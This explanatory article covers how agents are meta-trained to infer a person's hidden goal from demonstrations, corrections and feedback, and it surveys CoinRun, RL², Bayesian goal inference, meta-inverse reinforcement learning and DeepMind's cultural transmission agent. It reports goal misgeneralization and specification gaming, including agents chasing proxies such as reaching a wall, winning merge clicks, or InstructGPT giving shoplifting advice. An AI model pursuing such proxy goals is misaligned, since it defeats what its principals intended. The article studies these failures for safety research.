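# Training agents to infer a person's intended goal from demonstrations and feedback

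## Training agents to find out their goal

Most AI agents that learn by trial and error learn a single goal. Engineers choose it, write a reward for it, and train the agent until it earns plenty of that reward. Some researchers instead pick a new goal for every round of training and don't tell the agent what it is. The agent can score well only by working out what someone wants from corrections, signs of approval or an expert's behaviour. After training, it does the same with new goals, without further changes to its neural network. This matters to AI safety researchers because an agent trained the ordinary way can earn full reward throughout training and still end up pursuing a different goal.

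Both methods use reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment, a program returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour) to make actions that brought reward more likely. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. The principal is the person or party whose goal the agent should serve. The intended goal is what the principal wants done, which can differ from a goal that merely fits the reward or some other signal.

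### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well trained agents perform on levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

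These rules don't reward reaching the right-hand end of the level. But the coin is always there, so an agent that runs right and dodges obstacles earns as much as one that looks for coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like this and then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped and dodged as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

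How often such an agent picks up the coin is a poor guide to its goal, because the coin is often on its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible to an agent trained in the standard way, and its score hardly changed.

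Langosco's group also tested whether the agents had learned to run right or to go to the wall where the coin used to be, since the two look the same in an ordinary level. They made the end wall passable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it. Their training method also uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and its estimates were highest just in front of the wall. So the network that chose the agent's actions had learned to run right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, not the coin.

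Targets like these are proxy goals: they earn the same reward as the intended goal in training and come apart from it elsewhere.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Under Shah and colleagues' more exact definition, the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning would get it to do the task well. By a goal, they mean a description under which the behaviour looks like a good solution to some task, so the network need not represent a goal internally or "desire" anything.

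The CoinRun agent's failure differs from what is often called specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent does it. Langosco and colleagues point out that the agent's score helps distinguish the two, since an agent that exploits a bad reward scores highly on that reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward it was trained with.

It also differs from a loss of competence. Shah's group had an agent that navigated a three-dimensional world of obstacles and coloured spheres. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent failed to generalize, but its behaviour didn't fit any goal. The distinction matters because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm. In that world, an incompetent agent usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while one that skilfully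 visits the wrong spheres can score far below zero.

Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical version of the test, which compares how likely a goal-seeking agent and an arbitrary unoptimized policy would each be to produce the observed path. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralizing policy was goal-seeking, and 0.07 for a policy that had lost its competence. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

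Outside toy worlds, it can be hard to tell whether an agent was trained on the wrong reward or learned the wrong goal from a correct one. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when a user asked for it. Its training may have contained few harmful requests, so it could have learned the goal "give an informative answer" without any feedback contradicting it. But the people who judged its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred the shoplifting advice, which would mean the feedback was wrong. Shah's group did not settle which explanation was correct.

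### Hiding the goal

Moving the coin around during training fixes the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it could then find them anywhere. But someone had to notice the confusion first, and the repaired agent still has one goal, coins, fixed in its weights. If the principal wanted it to leave the coins alone for once, it could not find that out.

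The goal can instead vary between rounds. At the start of each round, the training program draws a goal from a task distribution (the set of possible tasks and how often each occurs) and scores the agent on it without revealing it to the agent. If different goals call for different behaviour, no fixed routine does well on all of them, so the agent has to find out which goal applies. Meta-training is training across many tasks so that the finished agent can learn a new one from experience alone.

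For this the agent needs a memory. Two groups published nearly the same design in November 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both used a recurrent network, whose internal activations carry over from one time step to the next. In RL² the procedure runs as follows:

1. The program draws a task at random, for instance a maze with a target in an unknown place.
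2. The agent plays several episodes in that same task. The whole series is a trial.
3. At each step the network receives what it now observes, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
4. The activations persist from one episode to the next and reset only when a new trial begins.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the entire trial.

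The fifth step gives the agent a reason to explore. A detour in the first episode is worthwhile if it reveals where the target is, because the later episodes also count. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a single network that learns slowly across tasks through its weights and adapts quickly within a task through its activations. After training, the experimenters freeze the weights, so the agent can then learn only in context, from what it observes and remembers.

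Duan and colleagues found that an RL² agent does learn in bandit problems, in which it chooses repeatedly among options with unknown pay-offs. With 10 options and 100 choices, its total reward averaged 83.5, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for this problem. With 50 options and 500 choices it fell behind, at 438.9 against 463.7. In small mazes it needed 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, although it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. The maze figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

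Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether an agent will give up immediate reward for information. One of eleven options always gave a small reward, but the size of that reward revealed which of the others gave the highest reward, 5. An agent that maximized only its next reward would never choose the informative option, because it gave 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a random choice among the others. The trained agent chose it once, at the start, and then chose the best option every time. In another experiment, the agent saw two unfamiliar images, one that earned a point and one that lost a point. The successful agents had to guess the first time but chose correctly from the second time on, with images that had never appeared in training. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the network's input in the bandit tasks, performance dropped to chance, so the trained weights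 alone were not enough to find the best option.

This simple recipe still works well. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that plain recurrent networks did well in a comparison with more specialized methods. Recurrent networks joined to a hypernetwork (a network that produces the weights of another) did best.

Wang also found that agents trained on two options with linked pay-offs, where one being good meant the other was bad, did worse than other agents when the pay-offs were independent. The learning procedure inside the network had come to rely on the link in its training tasks, and it kept relying on it in tasks where the link didn't exist.

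### Why the training world varies

Hiding the goal achieves little if the agent can memorize the training environments. With twenty training mazes, a large network could store a route for each and recognize the maze by its walls. Domain randomization prevents this by randomly varying features of the training environment, so that there are too many variations to memorize.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, hypothesize that a network with a memory will learn to adapt if its capacity is too small to store a separate solution for each training environment. They trained a robot hand entirely in simulation and randomized friction, gravity, object size, delays and sensor noise. In the automatic form of this technique, the ranges change with the agent's performance. Training starts from a single simulated world. The program then sets one feature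 to the edge of its current range, draws the rest at random and measures how well the agent does. It moves that edge outward if average performance is good and pulls it back if performance is poor. The researchers report clear signs of learning at test time in the network's memory. The robot had to infer the physics but not its goal, because the target position of the cube was among its inputs.

Randomization teaches an agent to adapt only to what varies. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was on the right in every one.

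Occasional training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal may not be enough either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for this. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. A policy that follows only the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops somewhere within a margin ε of the best possible score, so if α is no larger than ε, the training objective doesn't rule out the proxy policy. The paper's experiments with a simulated mouse in mazes are consistent with this. In two games, agents trained with domain randomization kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished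 the goals. In a third game, 1% was enough.

### Where evidence about the goal comes from

In the bandit and maze experiments, the agent learns its task from the reward it receives. A principal in the real world rarely supplies a running score. The designers therefore split the two roles in training: the program still computes a reward from the hidden goal and uses it to adjust the weights, while the agent gets signals of the sort that a person could give. (In some experiments it sees its past reward too.)

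A demonstration is the most direct of these. A scripted bot or a person does the task while the agent watches. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) trained an agent that follows a human along a rewarding path through an unfamiliar world and retraces the path after the human has left. Cultural transmission means acquiring behaviour from another agent and keeping it after that agent has gone.

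Several goals may explain the same demonstration. Shah and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose software learns to book flights from her past choices. Alice dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices. She has twice chosen a non-stop night flight over alternatives that each had one stop. The same choices fit a traveller who dislikes stops and enjoys expensive night flights, and software that infers those preferences will pick the worst flight on the list for her. To choose between such explanations, an agent needs a demonstrator model, which is an explicit or learned assumption about how a goal produces the observed behaviour.

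Language corrections provide a different kind of information, namely how the agent's last attempt missed the goal. For example, a person might say that the agent picked up the right cup but put it on the wrong table. To use a correction, the agent must have already tried something and be able to connect the words to what it did.

Evaluative feedback is a judgement such as approval, a rating, or a preference for one attempt over another. It is easy to give, but it does not show the agent what to do instead. It can also lead the agent to learn a proxy for the intended goal. Shah's group imagine a programming system that trains on people's comparisons of proposed code changes and comes to pursue getting people to click the "merge" button. As long as writing useful code is the best way to get that click, a system with either goal receives the same feedback.

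### Two claims

The hope is that agents trained in this way take their goal from the principal. Training pushes them toward this because no single goal stored in the weights would have earned high reward across the whole task distribution. If they do, a principal who wants something new can show or tell the agent, and it will change course without retraining. Theorists formalize this relationship as the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows.

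Sceptics claim that the agent has learned a habit that happened to serve the principal in every training task. One such habit is copying a partner. Shah's group studied an agent whose training partners, when it had any, always showed it the correct solution. They found that it kept following an "anti-expert", a partner that shows a wrong one. Asking questions can also be a habit. The same group gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked dialogues in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?"

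Both claims predict the same behaviour on tasks like those in training, so a high score on those tasks doesn't favour either. Tests can distinguish between the two claims when the signal and the intended goal call for different behaviour.

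## How behaviour and signals become a belief about the goal

Someone walks through a room that contains two objects, A and B, and an agent has to work out which one the person wants. The person has taken three steps, all towards A. The agent can't be certain, because people hesitate and take detours, but A is now a much better bet than B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the size of the change:

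P(g | D) ∝ P(g) ∏ P(d | g)

The agent's belief about the goal is P(g | D) ∝ P(g) ∏ P(d | g), where g is a possible goal and D is everything the agent has observed that bears on it. Each d is one piece of D, such as a step or a sign of approval. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any evidence, and P(d | g) is the likelihood, the probability of observing d if g is the goal. The sign ∏ means to multiply the likelihoods of all the pieces. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the agent calculates the right-hand side for every goal and scales the results to add up to 1.

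The likelihood is where the demonstrator model comes in. The usual choice is

P(d | g) ∝ exp(β U_g(d))

where U_g(d) is how well the option d serves the goal g, exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) is how reliably the person picks the better option. This time the scaling runs over all the options open to the person. With β at 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always chooses the best option. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

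In the room, let each step go either towards A or towards B, and let U be 1 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step away from it. If β is about 1.39, the person steps towards the goal 80% of the time. A step towards A is therefore four times as likely from someone who wants A (80%) as from someone who wants B (20%). If A and B were equally likely at the start, three such steps give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, or 64 to 1, in favour of A, and the agent should put the probability of A at 64/65, about 98.5%. If people in this room want B nine times out of ten, the same three steps give odds of 64 to 9, or about 7 to 1.

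### Why training pushes a network towards this rule

Meta-training can lead an agent to act as if it used Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs the rule into it. Suppose the training program runs 1,000 episodes, hides A as the goal in half of them and B in the other half, and uses a scripted demonstrator that steps the right way 80% of the time. On average, the demonstrator begins with three steps towards A in 256 of the A episodes (500 × 0.8³) and in 4 of the B episodes (500 × 0.2³). The agent has seen the same thing in all 260 episodes at that point, so it can't treat them differently. Its average reward over those episodes is highest if it acts like someone who gives A a probability of 256/260, or 64/65, which is also the probability Bayes' rule gives.

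Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, made this into a general theory. In their set-up, a program draws a hidden process at random, lets it generate a sequence of observations, and scores the network on how well it predicts each observation from the earlier ones. The score never depends directly on which process was drawn. Ortega and colleagues prove that the prediction with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian one, which averages over all the processes that could have produced the observations so far, weighted by how probable each now is. A trained network can produce this prediction using its memory, with fixed weights, because the most demanding part of the calculation took place during training.

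The frequencies in training therefore determine both the prior and the likelihood. The prior comes from the task distribution. If the program had hidden B in 900 episodes and A in 100, three steps towards A would have occurred in about 51 A episodes and 7 B episodes, which gives the same 7 to 1 ratio as before. The likelihood comes from how the training partners behave. An agent trained with a demonstrator that never takes a wrong step should learn to treat a single step as proof of the goal, which would lead to errors with real people, who sometimes take wrong steps.

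The agent needs to remember only the information in the history that is relevant to the goal. Ortega's group illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (heads seen + 1) / (tosses seen + 2), so the counts are enough, and heads-then-tails should leave the memory in the same state as tails-then-heads. They trained a small recurrent network to predict such tosses, and its memory states, when plotted, formed nearly the same lattice as the theoretical counts. For the agent in the room, the corresponding summary is the number of steps towards A minus the number towards B.

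How the agent acts on its belief depends on how the program scores it. If the program trains it to match the actions of an expert who knows the goal, it becomes a Thompson sampler, which takes each action with the probability, under its belief, that the expert would take it. At odds of 64 to 1 in favour of A, it would still set off towards B about once in 65 times. It can also change plans midway if it updates its belief after every step. An agent trained on reward should become Bayes-optimal, choosing the actions with the highest expected reward over the rest of the episode. It would always go to A, unless gathering more evidence first would raise its expected reward despite the delay.

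All this assumes that the network has reached the minimum of its training loss, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". It also requires enough memory, and the theory does not determine how the network responds to histories that were absent from training, such as longer episodes. The network may also handle rare goals badly, for the reason that Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave for rare training levels. An agent can score within 1% of the best possible without having learned to consider a goal that comes up in one episode in 1,000.

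### Whether trained networks do this

Testing the theory requires tasks whose Bayesian solution is known. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) chose 14 such tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. In ten, a recurrent network predicted the next item in a random sequence, and in four it played a two-option bandit problem. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks per task. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of an exact Bayesian agent. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but then converged on the same solution, as expected if the tasks determine the outcome.

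Similar behaviour could still come from different computations, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared memory states. They trained a small translator network to convert one agent's memory state into the other's, and checked whether the converted state led to the same outputs. It did when they converted from the trained network to the exact Bayesian agent, but often didn't in the other direction, probably because the trained network stores more than it needs. For example, the Bayesian agent has one memory state for both heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the trained network may have two, and the Bayesian state doesn't determine which one the translator should produce.

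In one of their control tests, on the bandit tasks, the memory states of untrained networks also translated well. The researchers suspect that a large random network stores its inputs almost verbatim, so its memory can contain the right information even if the network doesn't use it. Reading an agent's belief about the goal from its memory can therefore be misleading, and the match in outputs is stronger evidence.

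These experiments support the Bayesian account of goal inference only indirectly, because the hidden quantity was a coin's bias or an option's pay-off and nobody demonstrated anything. The tasks were also small enough for training to converge. Mikulik's group note that in harder tasks the network may be unable to implement the Bayesian solution, or training may not find it, and that little is known about what the network learns then. In an early example, the RL² agents fell short on the largest bandit problem.

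Most of this work used recurrent networks, which must compress the past into a memory of fixed size. A transformer can instead keep a separate record (a token) of each past observation and look back at all of them. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) examines what a small transformer computes when it learns a task in context. Fang and Rajan gave the transformer a log of exploration in a new environment, with the rewards marked, and trained it to predict the best next move from a given location. As in Ortega's recipe for a Thompson sampler, the training target was an expert's action. The environments were 5 × 5 grids and branching mazes with the reward in a different place each time, and the test environments used location codes that the network had not seen before.

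In the grids, the transformer performed almost as well as possible after seeing the reward once in the log. When the log contained only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in over 60% of test runs, compared with 2% for a policy that moved at random. Standard learning algorithms trained on the same logs did much worse. Fang and Rajan found that the transformer did part of the calculation as each observation came in, stored the intermediate results in the tokens for those observations, and retrieved them when it had to act. This differs from both textbook methods, which are updating a value for each location step by step, and building a map and searching it for a route when it's time to move.

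That is compatible with the Bayesian theory, which is mainly about which behaviour earns the best average score. Many internal procedures can produce that behaviour. But the result makes it less likely that someone inspecting a transformer would find an explicit record of the odds on A and B. The experiment also had no demonstrator. The network learned where the reward was from marked rewards, so it is still a guess that a transformer that infers goals from someone's behaviour would work the same way.

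### One likelihood for many signals

Steps towards an object are only one kind of evidence about a person's goal. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose that the formula with β covers most other kinds too, if we treat every signal as a choice. The designer has to specify which options the person chose from and which robot behaviour each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call this second part grounding, and it is needed because a reward function can score a path through a room but not a sentence or the press of a button.

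| Signal | Options the person chose from | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every path the person could have taken | the path itself |
| Comparison | the two attempts on show | the attempt itself |
| Physical correction | every push the person could have given | the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | switching the robot off, or doing nothing | stopping where it is, or carrying on |
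| Instruction in words | every instruction the person might have given | any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Approval or disapproval | +1 or −1 | what the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |

The inferred goal depends as much on the options a person had as on the one they chose. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The formula accounts for this because "stand still" is among the possible instructions. Approval also depends on a comparison. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people reward and punish a robot according to how its performance compares with their expectations. A −1 therefore means that the person expected better, and the same attempt may receive a +1 from someone who expected less.

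Because all these signals have the same form, the agent can multiply their likelihoods, each with its own β. Suppose the agent in the room has seen the three steps towards A but sets off towards B, and the person switches it off. Reaching the right object is worth 1, reaching the wrong one −1, and stopping 0, and β is still 1.39. A person who wants A would then switch the agent off with a probability of 80%, and a person who wants B with a probability of 20%. Switching it off is therefore as strong evidence for A as one more step towards A, and raises the odds from 64 to 1 to 256 to 1.

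The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent given the goal, but they often aren't. For example, a person who misremembers where B is may take three steps in the wrong direction, and the agent would count that one mistake as three separate pieces of evidence.

Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from the assumption that people settle for an option that is good enough. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best reward by some average amount, the formula with β gives the distribution that adds the fewest other assumptions. The larger the shortfall, the smaller β. If β is infinite, the person is assumed never to err, so every choice becomes a strict constraint on the goal, and one stray step towards B would permanently rule out A.

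A shared formula also lets an agent calculate which kind of signal it would learn most from. In small experiments by Jeon's group, demonstrations were the most informative when the agent knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning its estimate of the reward. The group also suggests that a person's choice of signal is informative. If someone switches a robot off instead of just correcting it, whatever it was about to do was probably bad.

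The agent usually can't see which options the person has. If the door to B is locked, a person who wants B may go to A as the next best choice, and an agent that assumes B was available will draw the wrong conclusion from every step. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with the wrong model of the person can end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. A meta-trained agent doesn't need a hand-written formula, but it faces the same problem because it learns its assumptions about options and errors from its training partners.

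### Writing the inferred goal down as a reward

A meta-trained agent's belief about the goal is spread over its memory, where people can't easily check it. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning also trains across many tasks, but the system outputs an explicit reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour, and the meta version learns from many tasks how to do this quickly. An explicit reward can also carry over to settings where the demonstrator's movements would no longer work, since an agent can work out new movements that earn it.

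The difficulty is that a handful of demonstrations fits a huge number of reward functions, especially when the input is an image and the reward function is a neural network. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use other tasks to narrow the choice. Their method, MandRIL, looks for good starting weights for the reward network:

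1. The program picks a training task and a few of its demonstrations.
2. It calculates where an agent that follows the current reward would go, and compares this with where the demonstrator went.
3. It adjusts a copy of the reward network to shrink the difference.
4. It checks how well the adjusted copy explains other demonstrations of the same task.
5. It changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment gives a better result.

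MandRIL's starting weights act as the prior, because a few small adjustments to them can only reach nearby reward functions. For simple linear models, this is exactly Bayesian inference with a bell-shaped prior centred on the starting weights. For deep networks, Xu and colleagues call it a coarse approximation of Bayesian inference. Unlike the agents described so far, MandRIL changes its weights at test time, so it doesn't learn in context.

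The tests used simulated houses seen from a first-person view, where the demonstrator either went to a target or carried an object somewhere else. The figures below are success rates on new tasks with five demonstrations each.

| Method | Pick up and carry, familiar houses | Go to target, familiar houses | Pick up and carry, new houses | Go to target, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
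| Learning each reward from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary pre-training on all tasks, then tuning | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL before it sees the demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

The gain is mostly in the harder task of picking up and carrying. For going to a target, experience of other tasks adds little to what five demonstrations already provide. Ordinary pre-training did worse than no pre-training, so the benefit comes from training for quick adaptation, not from exposure to other tasks alone.

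Xu's group also tried methods closer to the in-context agents, in which a network takes the demonstrations as extra input. They used SpriteWorld, a top-down game in which the demonstrator walks to one of three small pictures (sprites), avoids the other two and prefers some kinds of ground to others. The networks did well in the layout used in the demonstrations but badly when the objects were moved, which suggests that they had memorized routes. These were 2019 networks and training sets, so the result doesn't show that in-context inference must fail here. With 20 or more demonstrations, learning from scratch did as well as MandRIL.

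MandRIL requires knowing which demonstrations belong to the same task and how the environment responds to each action. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) drops both requirements. One network infers a code for the task, m, from a single demonstration, and another computes a reward from that code, a situation and an action. The first network is the closest thing in this literature to a separate component for P(g | D), because it outputs a probability distribution over codes. The system trains on unsorted demonstrations and has to learn the codes itself.

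The reward network could ignore m and learn one average reward for all tasks. Yu and colleagues prevent this by also training the system so that m can be recovered from the behaviour that the reward for m produces. They report that their method infers the reward of a new task from one demonstration in four continuous-control problems, including a maze and a robot arm that pushes objects, and compares well with earlier imitation and inverse reinforcement learning methods.

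Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, extended the method to large populations whose members want different things. Using records of New York taxi rides, they assumed two types of driver and inferred what each preferred. The resulting policy raised drivers' average profit by 2.3% to 3.4% in a simulation. However, the profit function used to score it already included the two driver types, so the gain isn't independent evidence that real drivers have those preferences.

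### A goal that training left out

The room may also contain a third object, C, behind A. Training only ever rewarded A or B, so the prior for C is zero. A demonstrator who wants C starts walking towards A, and after three steps the agent is 98.5% sure that the goal is A. The demonstrator then walks past A and keeps going. Each further step leads away from both A and B, so it has a probability of 20% under either goal and leaves the odds at 64 to 1. Ten such steps have a probability of about one in ten million under either goal. A human observer would have concluded long before then that the list of goals was incomplete. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other, and the probability of C stays at zero whatever the demonstrator does.

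If C had been a third training goal, as common as A and B, the agent would have been undecided between A and C after the first three steps, and three steps past A would have made C 64 times as likely as A. Adding C to the training tasks therefore fixes this case, as placing coins randomly fixed CoinRun, but only if someone thinks of C in time. The theory assumes that someone has, because Ortega and colleagues restrict it to cases in which the training program can draw the true process. Their bound on how much worse a Bayesian predictor does than one that knows the true process depends on log(1/P), where P is the prior probability of that process, so the bound goes to infinity as P goes to zero.

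A real network won't follow this arithmetic exactly. If a demonstrator walks ten steps past A, the resulting history almost certainly never appeared in training, so the network's response depends on how it generalizes. It may wait at A, or it may follow the demonstrator to C because it learned to follow in training. Neither response would show that it had inferred the goal.

An agent can sometimes infer a goal that involves an object it never saw in training. Xu and colleagues also tested MandRIL on SpriteWorld with new sprites, and it still did better than the other methods. After training on many different sprites, it had apparently learned something more general than a list of them, such as that the goal is whatever the demonstrator walks up to. But every training task had one sprite as the goal and two as obstacles, so a demonstrator who wanted to visit two sprites in turn would fall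 outside that structure. MandRIL might still infer this goal with enough demonstrations because it continues to update its weights, whereas an agent with fixed weights can consider only the goals that its memory has learned to represent.

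## Learning to follow a demonstrator and remember what it showed

An agent with fixed weights can use a demonstration by following the demonstrator or by remembering what the demonstrator did. Following is enough while the demonstrator is present, but someone who shows a robot how to lay a table also wants the robot to lay it the next day, when the demonstrator is gone.

Google DeepMind built an agent that follows a demonstrator and remembers what it showed. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, a 2022 preprint, describes the agent, and Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) give the published account in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. Few-shot imitation means copying a behaviour after seeing it once or a few times. The published version drops some of the preprint's tests and puts more emphasis on the finding that, in a simple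 enough world, the agent eventually no longer needs the demonstrator.

The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* describes two earlier projects whose agents could follow an expert, but neither produced an agent that could watch an expert's route and then repeat it alone in the same episode. Diana Borsa and colleagues (2017) rewarded agents only for reaching a place in a grid maze, and the agents learned to find an expert and follow it. Agents trained in a four-room maze also followed the expert in a nine-room maze. When Borsa's group withdrew the expert over the course of training, the agent learned to solve the nine-room maze alone, but it did so through changes to its weights. Kamal Ndousse and colleagues (2021) showed more rigorously that agents that learn from others do better on new tasks and on tasks that are too hard to solve by exploring alone.

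### The game

DeepMind's environment, GoalCycle3D, is a three-dimensional version of a grid game that Ndousse's group invented. It is a square of simulated ground with bumps, obstacles and several coloured spheres. At the start of each episode, the program randomly places the spheres and chooses a cyclic order, a loop that visits every sphere once and returns to the first. The program doesn't reveal the order to the agent.

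The scoring works as follows:

- The first sphere a player enters always earns +1.
- Each further sphere earns +1 if it continues the loop.
- A wrong sphere costs a point, and the player must carry on as if that sphere were its first.
- Going back into the sphere it has just left earns nothing.

The player scores the same for going round the loop in either direction. With n spheres, a player that guesses has a 2/(n−1)! chance of getting the whole loop right, where (n−1)! is (n−1) × (n−2) × … × 1. Any sphere is right as the first. Two of the other n−1 spheres are right as the second, because the player may go either way round. That choice sets the direction, so only one unvisited sphere is right at each later step. For five spheres, the chance is 2/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1, or 1 in 12. It is 1 in 3 for four spheres and 1 in 60 for six.

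Visiting only some of the spheres also lowers the score. In a typical game with five spheres, a scripted player that went round the full loop scored 23.5 on average, and one that went round only four scored 12.6.

The agent sees with simulated laser ranging, using a 14 × 14 grid of rays. Each ray returns the kind of object it hit, the distance and, for spheres, the colour. The agent can walk, turn, jump and crouch. Its network also receives the reward from the previous time step, so the agent can find out that a sphere was wrong, but only after being penalised for it.

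### Five ingredients

The team calls its recipe MEDAL-ADR, after memory, expert, dropout, attention loss and automatic domain randomization.

The expert is a scripted bot that knows the hidden order and walks round the loop. The agent gets no reward for staying close to the bot or copying it, so watching is useful only because the bot's route reveals the order. A short proof in the supplement shows that if the agent could observe everything that determines its reward, and learned a separate value for every possible situation, the expert's behaviour would add no information and reinforcement learning could not teach the agent to use it.

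The agent's memory is a recurrent network with 512 units, of the same general type as in RL². Without it, the agent could not connect the sphere in front of it with the one the bot entered a minute earlier.

The attention loss trains the network to track the bot. While learning from reward, the network also has to predict, from its memory, where the bot is relative to the agent. The training algorithm weights errors in this prediction ten times as heavily as the main objective. The correct position comes from a sensor that only the training algorithm reads, so the finished agent doesn't need the sensor.

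Expert dropout means hiding the bot for parts of the episode. At each time step, the bot switches between visible and hidden with a small probability p. At the start of training, p is 20/1800, so each stretch lasts 90 steps on average and an 1,800-step episode has about 20 switches. While the bot is hidden, an agent that remembers the order keeps getting reward, but one that can only follow gets almost none.

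The fifth ingredient, automatic domain randomization, keeps changing the worlds as the agent improves, based on a measure of how much the agent benefits from the expert.

### Measuring what the agent learns from the expert

A high score doesn't show that an agent learned anything from the bot, since it might have found the order alone. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore run the same task three times, with the bot present throughout, with the bot present for the first half, and without the bot. They combine the agent's three scores into a measure of cultural transmission, CT:

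CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores in the three runs, and E is the expert's score. The table shows what different agents would get if the expert scored 20.

| Agent | Bot throughout | Bot for the first half | No bot | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the bot and remembers the order | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the bot and remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
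| Follows imperfectly and remembers part of the order | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Finds the order without the bot | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Never learned to play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A CT near 1 is unambiguous, but lower values aren't. According to the preprint, the measure does not distinguish well between perfect following and a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall. Both the best and the worst player can have a CT of 0, so that value can only be interpreted alongside the score.

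CT also depends on how well the agent does alone, so it can be near 1 only in a world that is too hard for the agent without help.

### From following to remembering to working alone

The team first trained an agent without automatic domain randomization, in a small, flat, empty world with four spheres. (The published article gives its size as 20 × 20 metres, the preprint and the supplement as 16 × 16.) CT and the score moved through four phases:

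1. The agent learned to move about and explored, and its score hardly improved.
2. It learned to follow the bot. CT rose to 0.75, the value for pure following.
3. It learned to remember the loop and continue when the bot disappeared. CT approached 1, and the score kept rising.
4. It learned to find the loop without the bot. CT fell back towards 0 while the score rose further.

In the fourth phase, the agent tried spheres and used the rewards to work out the order. It then ran the loop more efficiently than the bot, which always walked through the centre of each sphere although touching the edge is enough.

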